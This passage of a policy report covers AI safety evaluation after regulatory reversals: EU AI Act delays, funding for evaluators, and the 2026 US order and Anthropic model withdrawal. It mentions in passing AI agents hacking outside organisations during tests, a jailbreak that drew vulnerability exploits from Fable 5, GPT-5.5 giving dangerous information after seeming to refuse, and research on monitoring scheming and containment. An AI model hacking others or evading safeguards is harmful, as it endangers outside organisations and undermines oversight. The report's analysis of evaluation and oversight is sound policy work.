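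DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued in its *AI omnibus* (2026) that compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities. It also wanted deeper changes to the Act. On the related concern of cost, EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reported that several scholars feared the Act's obligations would discourage companies from using AI and slow innovation.

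Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements, so the claim that compliance is impossible without them goes too far. The other ways are more expensive and make a regulator's agreement less certain, especially for a small company. The lawmakers made this more modest argument, citing higher costs and a heavier burden than expected.

Critics thought the EU should have helped companies comply on time, and one told Euronews that lawmakers should make compliance easier "instead of cutting down on consumer rights". The Omnibus states that its changes do not reduce the level of protection. That is true of the Act's eventual requirements for most systems, but the delay reduces protection until they apply. Discrimination and data protection law will still protect someone who applies for a job in 2027, but the employer's software may never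 have had the checks that the Act was supposed to guarantee by then.

The association of Germany's TÜV companies, which test products for safety, objected more to moving products out of the Act than to the new dates. In a press release carried by Kloepfel Consulting, it warned of a regulatory gap lasting years and of separate rules for the same technology. TÜV companies had a financial interest because they would earn money from assessments. Their warning applies to machinery in the final law, although lawmakers set the August 2028 date specifically to avoid a gap.

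The evidence supports some delay, since only one relevant standard was ready in July 2026 and the authorities in several countries were not ready. Late standards do much less to justify the grace period, because they are no reason to exempt a tool sold shortly before December 2027 from assessment after the standards arrive. The delay also makes future deadlines less credible. A company that prepared for August 2026 has learned that waiting was cheaper, and it may prepare less for the next date. The lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have the necessary support in place in good time to avoid further delays, but they set no automatic penalty if it fails to do so.

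### General-purpose models and outside evaluation

The duties on general-purpose models did not depend on the unfinished standards, because the Commission had a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter commits companies to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It can also do so if it searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, companies are to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model,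 including versions with fewer safeguards, to research its risks.

No American law in force in December 2026 goes as far, but the commitment is weaker than an audit requirement. The code is voluntary, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", without the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards provide. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal implementing act, which closed one possible way of extending it to developers that had not signed. A shortage of evaluators can excuse a company from using them, so if evaluators leave the field after an American reversal, European demand could weaken too.

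### What the AI Office buys

The Commission's AI Office also pays for evaluations directly. Its largest known purchase is a tender worth €9,080,000 in six parts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the budgets for three parts: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control. That leaves €3.48 million for harmful manipulation, risks to society, and software for testing AI agents. The post cited the tender as an example of public money that AI safety organisations were missing.

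For each of the five risk areas, the Commission wanted contractors to run workshops on how harm might occur, set thresholds, build new tests and brief officials on developments. It could also order red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. Secrecy helps prevent developers from training their models to pass the tests, but other researchers cannot reuse them, just as they cannot read the assessments that the American centre stopped publishing in June 2026.

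In February 2026, less than three months after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, its choice for the CBRN work became public. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, as leader of a three-year project with SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors. If the group receives the whole €1.8 million, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year. That would pay for about two people at the $350,000 the Institute for Progress allows for one technical employee at the American centre.

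The contract is small, and its connection to a regulator is worth more than the money. The AI Office can use the results to monitor developers. The Commission can require access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and demand that its developer reduce a risk or restrict the model. European law therefore offers evaluators funding, access and a user with authority over developers. SecureBio (2026) described the work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI in the United States. An evaluator with government customers in both Europe and the United States is better placed to survive a policy reversal by either.

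The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the office can inspect premises, order access, and appoint independent experts and auditors. If it finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of its investigation from the company. The law also requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, but does not specify an amount.

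### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new position within three months, sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 after AI agents from both companies had hacked outside organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales.

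The Act may not cover these incidents, since it exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach when the questions became public. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the hacks might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that interpretation prevails, developers will need evidence that they can contain a model before they release it, which will create demand for evaluators who study containment. If the exemption applies, the Act's testing duties will have much less force during development, when a developer may be using its most capable model only internally.

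### Britain's promised bill

Britain has announced binding rules for AI developers but has not enacted them. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim but included no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn UK AISI into a more independent public body. The government then delayed the bill, first into 2025 and later until at least 2026, as ministers considered a broader law and watched the new American administration. It had still not introduced a bill in December 2026. UK AISI's researchers have a large budget and frequent access to new models, but not the legal right to test them that Kyle described.

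## What happened to funding for evaluation work after the reversals

Total funding for AI safety research rose after the reversals, mainly because private donors gave much more. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving, more than tripled its technical safety grants in 2025, the year the United States revoked its executive order and redirected its AI Safety Institute. Public money for research continued in the United States and Britain, but a shared fund backed by the leading developers announced no new grants in the first ten months of 2026. Most published totals cover AI safety as a whole, so readers can only estimate the evaluators' share.

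### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024

In 2024 the field's largest donor was Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Around the start of November that year, its public database listed around $28 million in grants for technical AI safety. Evaluations and benchmarks received about $19 million of this, or 68 per cent, and many of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Its grants for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

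These figures are rough. They come from sorting grants mostly by title, which probably put some in the wrong category. They also leave out the last two months of the year and any grants that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet posted, so they overstate the fall since 2022. Open Philanthropy also paid for much of its training and recruitment work from a separate programme.

The 2024 total was low for reasons that had little to do with policy. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held the work back and that the organisation had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Some of the later growth therefore came from Open Philanthropy making up for its earlier shortfall.

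### The growth in private giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. These figures are the fairest comparison with the earlier $28 million, because they also count technical research and the $46 million covers the full year.

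Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, gives a broader total that also counts security and field-building, which includes training and recruiting researchers. By that count, giving rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the organisation was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone.

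The more than $1 billion that Coefficient gave in 2025 covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, while the $1 billion for 2026 is for AI. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that its AI funding stayed flat. Comparing the $28 million in technical safety grants with the 2025 total for all AI work would give a more than twelvefold increase, when technical safety grants grew about 3.4 times.

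The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the public grantmaking platform Manifund, gives figures for the other large donors as of 1 November 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and most of those for 2026 are targets or projections.

| Donor | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million | $1 billion |
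| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million (estimate) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million (earlier target) |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | Up to $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | British pooled fund | No annual figure | $100 million (target) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
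| Lightcone Commons | Grant process for several donors, launched in 2026 | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent projects | $15 million (estimate) | $40 million (estimate) |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million (estimate) |

The $409 million figure for Coefficient includes both its main AI fund and a fund for catastrophic risks in general, which is one reason it exceeds Coefficient's own total of $351 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, then rose sharply in 2026.

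With four smaller donors included, the bulletin's figures total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because donors often give through one another's funds. Moskovitz, for example, is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

### How much went to evaluations

Coefficient's published totals do not separate evaluations from other technical research. If evaluations received 68 per cent of its technical safety money in all of 2024, they got about $31 million. That amount would have shrunk in 2025 only if their share had fallen below 20 per cent. Evaluators therefore probably received more money after the reversals, although they may have gained much less than the rest of the field.

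Some of the largest recent grants went to work outside evaluation. Coefficient approved $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation that will research alignment, or how to make AI systems act as intended. That is more than ten times the 2026 funding of CAISI, the American centre, which is about $15 million. Redwood Research, which studies ways to control untrusted models, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, whose work is closer to evaluation, is to receive $68 million over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking.

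Coefficient also wants more evaluators than it has found. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) lists additional specialised third-party auditors among the projects Coefficient would like to help start. Muehlhauser, who leads some of its AI grantmaking, wrote that the main limit was having too few staff who could find and check good projects. When Coefficient failed to hire a grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sat unspent for another year.

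A commenter found this hard to reconcile with the needs of existing groups, and said that five, including METR and Apollo Research, could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might be short of money even though the field's donors cannot spend all they have. It might want donors besides Coefficient, but their money was harder to get. Its extra projects might be useful, but not enough to fund, or it might be waiting for a busy grantmaker to review it.

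### Public research money

In the United States, federal money now supports research on some of the subjects that seemed most at risk when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI. AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, works with CAISI and funds university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. The AI Action Plan had recommended research on the first three but provided no funding for it.

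According to Manifund, the second round of AI Forge offered one-year awards of about $1.5 million and took proposals from American universities. This helps academic laboratories more than independent evaluators such as METR, which could at best join a university's project. One year is also a short time to build and use a new suite of tests.

UK AISI's research fund, the Alignment Project, has more than £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contributed, along with several philanthropic funds. The contributors have not published their shares, so it is unclear how much of the total is public money. The fund supports alignment research, so evaluators will benefit mainly where researchers need tests to see whether a method works.

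These programmes are separate from the running costs of the two governments' testing institutes and from the European AI Office's €9.08 million tender. The programmes show that governments kept paying for technical safety research after the reversals, but often for work on how to build or control AI systems rather than for checks on particular companies.

### The AI Safety Fund and other company money

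In October 2023, the month President Biden signed his executive order, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The four companies were the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The fund had a little over $10 million, and one of its aims was to make independent, standardised evaluations possible.

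The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals. Six of the funded projects' titles mention evaluations, benchmarks or red-teaming. SecureBio, for instance, received money to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by agents.

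The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over. The announcement does not link Meridian's closure to AI policy. But the handover removed an intermediary between the companies and the people they fund, some of whom test those companies' models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Manifund reports that the fund named its last grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding down.

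Other companies have since announced contributions, some of them larger. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, whose platform supplies human experts for AI work, committed $5 million in September for research on topics including red-teaming methods and models' awareness of being tested. Computing power is very useful to evaluators, but they also need money for salaries. Developers have also begun to pay some evaluators directly for work on the developers' own models.

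### Programmes that ended

A cancelled grant or closed team would be the clearest evidence that a reversal had cost researchers money, if the funder gave policy as the reason. Several funding programmes ended or paused in 2025 and 2026, but the reasons in Manifund's bulletin have little to do with governments. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, recorded only $1.2 million for 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. The Future of Life Institute paused its PhD fellowships while it reassessed them.

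A small evaluator could lose more from such a closure than from a change in federal policy. The Long-Term Future Fund typically gave between $10,000 and $150,000, often to individuals, and a person who needs $50,000 to build a benchmark cannot easily use a programme designed for teams of 20. But new sources of small grants have appeared. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth a total of $9.15 million by 1 November 2026.

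### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

Total funding rose after the reversals, but it might have risen more without them. If Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047, California's largest developers would presumably have paid for audits in 2026, on top of any donations. Estimating that lost income would require the number of audits, their price and the share of the work that would have gone to people who design tests. No record of these exists because the bill never became law.

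Coefficient's grants for AI and biosecurity have grown at similar rates, which suggests that a general expansion explains much of the growth in AI funding. From 2024 to 2025, its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million to $65 million and its AI grants, on the wider count, grew from $168 million to $351 million, so both slightly more than doubled. By September 2026 biosecurity had received more than $150 million for the year, at least five times the 2024 total, and Coefficient expected its AI grants for the year to reach about six times their 2024 total. The comparison is rough, because concern about AI has also made engineered pandemics seem more urgent.

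Coefficient Giving's own explanation fits this reading. It attributed the faster pace to expectations that very powerful AI might arrive sooner than experts had thought and that a wave of new donors might soon follow. The CEO's letter added that more capable models had made safety experiments easier. Neither document presents the growth as a replacement for lost regulatory demand. The letter does name cuts in government development aid as a source of new giving opportunities, so Coefficient was willing to mention a government's retreat where it thought one mattered.

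Other donors may have given more because governments did less. If so, part of the new philanthropic money replaced public or compulsory spending, and the field gained less than the totals suggest. Strong regulation might also have persuaded some donors that evaluations no longer needed their help. The available figures cannot separate these effects, but they rule out a collapse in funding, which researchers might reasonably have feared in early 2025.

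### What a donor cannot supply

A donor can pay an evaluator's staff but cannot give them a legal right to test a model or make anyone act on what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Most evaluators have had much less access, and no donor could have bought METR's without Anthropic's agreement.

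Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR would have no authority over the company "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". That is a fair description of the legal position. Gyges also concluded that METR could not be a meaningful check at all, which is less certain, because a published assessment can embarrass a company or inform a regulator even if its author has no power to stop a release. But if Anthropic ended the arrangement, more donations to METR would not restore it.

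Donors have also tried to gain access indirectly with money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies, to look for security risks such as leaks and escapes from test environments. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. The prize gives companies a reason to admit inspectors, but a company can still refuse if it values its secrets more than the money.

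### Donors with ties to AI companies

The growth of private funding has also raised doubts about evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that includes METR. The post describes overlapping staff and boards, people moving between AI companies and evaluators, and heavy support from charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. For example, one member's chief executive had previously worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

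According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and its check on employment misses recent jobs and pending offers. The post also observes that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. These are mostly arguments about incentives and do not establish that any particular report was biased. Still, readers cannot judge how serious a donor's conflict of interest is if they cannot learn what the donor owns.

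Much of the money expected will come from the AI industry. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders plan to give away 80 per cent of their equity. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies listed, although only part of that would go to AI safety.

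Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A fall in AI shares could reduce evaluators' income just as struggling developers had more reason to cut corners. The new donors would make funding less concentrated by one measure, since the bulletin's figures show Coefficient's share of giving by the listed donors falling from about 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. But the second-largest donor in 2026 would be the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI.

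Several donors have acted to reduce these conflicts:

- Coefficient said in October 2026 that by default it and its main funding partner keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their funding for AI policy does not affect their own wealth.
- Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing".
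- Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says that none of its donors dominates.

These steps deal well with personal profit but do less about the other problems. The couple's spokesman would not name the nonprofit that received the Anthropic shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether it funds evaluators. If it does, the amount it can give will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

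The evaluator METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

SecureBio's AI division tests OpenAI's models, while its detection division, which looks for early signs of outbreaks, received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. SecureBio has tried to limit the effect of this connection by giving the divisions separate leaders and budgets. In April, while the grant was pending, the AI division reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then provided the information in another form. This is good evidence that the prospect of a grant did not silence SecureBio in that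 case, although a gradual softening of its criticism over several years would be much harder to detect.

Relying heavily on one donor is a problem even when that donor has no ties to industry. If Coefficient changed its priorities, many safety organisations could lose their main source of income at once, much as they could after a political reversal. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents a broader donor base as protection against such changes, and names five principal supporters of the group's research. They offer less protection than five fully separate donors would, because one of them, the AI Safety Fund, received contributions from Schmidt Sciences, which is also one of the five, and from Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund is another.

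Anthropic accepts part of the case against private funding. It pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Government money would make evaluators less dependent on both AI companies and wealthy donors, but more exposed to the next change of policy.

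## New demand from security agencies, developers and courts

On 2 June 2026, 16 months after revoking President Biden's 2023 AI order, President Trump signed a new one inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Demand for evaluations was growing outside government too. Developers let outsiders check their safety claims, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents led to an independent investigation and a lawsuit. The security agencies were more powerful users of evaluations than those the 2023 order had created, but they wanted a narrower range of research and kept most of the results to themselves.

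### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June order to that announcement. Section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. The lead agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, was only one of several offices they had to consult.

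The first task was to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting CISA and White House advisers, decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't publicly define the threshold, whether by number of operations, a list of abilities or anything else, so only people with access to the classified process can tell what it is.

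The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the two sides would choose together. These partners might be companies that run critical infrastructure and want to find flaws in their own systems. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does.

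The agencies can run a good set of tests in thirty days but can seldom build one in that time, so they need tests that are ready in advance. The order provided no new money for such tests. It made all its work "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the only research grants it mentioned were for "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, found it unclear who would do the technical work of benchmarking and with what resources.

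A participant in a discussion published by AEI, a conservative think tank, said many people had asked why the NSA should define a covered model when CAISI has so much AI expertise. There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows how attackers work and is used to handling secrets. But CAISI can draw on its consortium, and the order creates nothing similar for the NSA, so an independent evaluator with a useful test would find it harder to know whom to approach.

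### Comparison with the 2023 order

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Above a public computing threshold | Above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and evasion of human control | Cyber threats |
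| Who tests | The developer | The government, for developers that take part |
| Who may read the results | The government, in confidence | The government, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

The 2026 order is voluntary, but a company that takes part hands over the model itself, not just its own test results. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, points out that the order alone could not lawfully have required this because it invokes no statute. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

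The briefing also describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The new threshold accordingly does not cover AI evading human control.

The new order offers outside evaluators little directly. It gives government testers access, and it allows but does not require agencies to share their assessments with researchers. Outside evaluators benefit only if an agency decides to buy a test or ask for help.

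### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

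Officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

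The letter's likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners from an AI model.

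On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline.

### How much CAISI's tests counted

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter.

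CAISI seems to have tested the model before the letter, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports another explanation from a senior official, who complained to Fox Business that the company's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. On that account, Anthropic's conduct mattered at least as much as any measurement of its model.

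CAISI's findings are known mainly from Anthropic, the company it tested. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had already reached that view of the original safeguards by 12 June, the letter went against its own department's experts. But Anthropic does not date the tests, and some must have come later, because the company built the improved safeguards after the letter. The administration had halted CAISI's public assessments that month, so outsiders could not check either Kessler's account or Anthropic's.

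Testing may have mattered more in the decision to restore the models. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick then withdrew the controls on the basis of a BIS evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. A satisfactory test result may have made it easier for them to succeed.

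The episode showed that the American government could and would take a model off the market, which no evaluator could have counted on in 2024. However, officials did not have to wait for a test or follow its result. *Transformer*'s "Washington made a frontier AI model disappear" criticised the decision as arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Without a threshold, an evaluator cannot know which findings would lead officials to act.

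Anthropic tested less capable models, including rivals' models, on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the comparison was the right one because it measures what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. Nobody had decided in advance how much added danger would justify a withdrawal.

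### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order, the export controls and the request to OpenAI together amount to a licensing system, even though section 3 of the order expressly states that it does not create one.

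Kessler's testimony supports much of that argument. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can still legally decline the 30-day review, but it has to consider how the Commerce Department might respond. This pressure could weaken if a developer learned to verify its users' nationality, because it could then obey such a letter and keep serving Americans.

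The threat makes access more dependable for government evaluators than one would expect from the wording of the order. It doesn't help METR or university laboratories, because no official has threatened a company for refusing them access.

### The framework outsiders cannot read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials discussed it with leading AI companies on 4 August. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wrote that only the companies taking part would learn the details.

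*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves a large gap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad result but cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so only tests before release can prevent an open model's spread.

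Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain the White House framework for testing AI models. The group also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The Information reported that it was still secret in early November 2026 (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

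The question about foreign governments matters to evaluators because UK AISI has often tested American models before release. If the framework restricted UK AISI's access, some of the new demand in Washington would replace demand in London. Nobody outside the participating companies and the government can tell whether the framework restricts it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities would help attackers choose models. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, a classified assessment might serve as the trigger for review, but it should be only a first screen. The article recommends that the government also use dangerous-capability evaluations, checks for important changes after training, incident reports, and the power to update the criteria. These additions would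 give outside researchers more to do, but only if the researchers knew what the government wanted to measure.

### A proposal for outside assessors

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a way to bring outsiders into the process without publishing everything. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who receive an early advantage.

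Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These are independent institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors, but government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform.

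These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu acknowledges that another layer of review takes time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

The proposed centres would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the Defense Department, which would appoint them to check standards set by the NSA, one of its own agencies. The plan would also do little for small nonprofit evaluators, which often lack secure facilities. They might have to sell their tests to one of the larger centres or work for it as subcontractors.

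### DualChem and the research that security agencies want

Security agencies need tests that measure how much a model helps someone carry out an attack. The order calls for such tests in cybersecurity, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then called CAISSI, also wants them for chemical and biological weapons. DualChem, which Scale AI released in October 2026, is a good example of what researchers can supply.

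DualChem contains 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemical compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem measures how much a model would help a novice and whether the model's safeguards respond sensibly to the danger.

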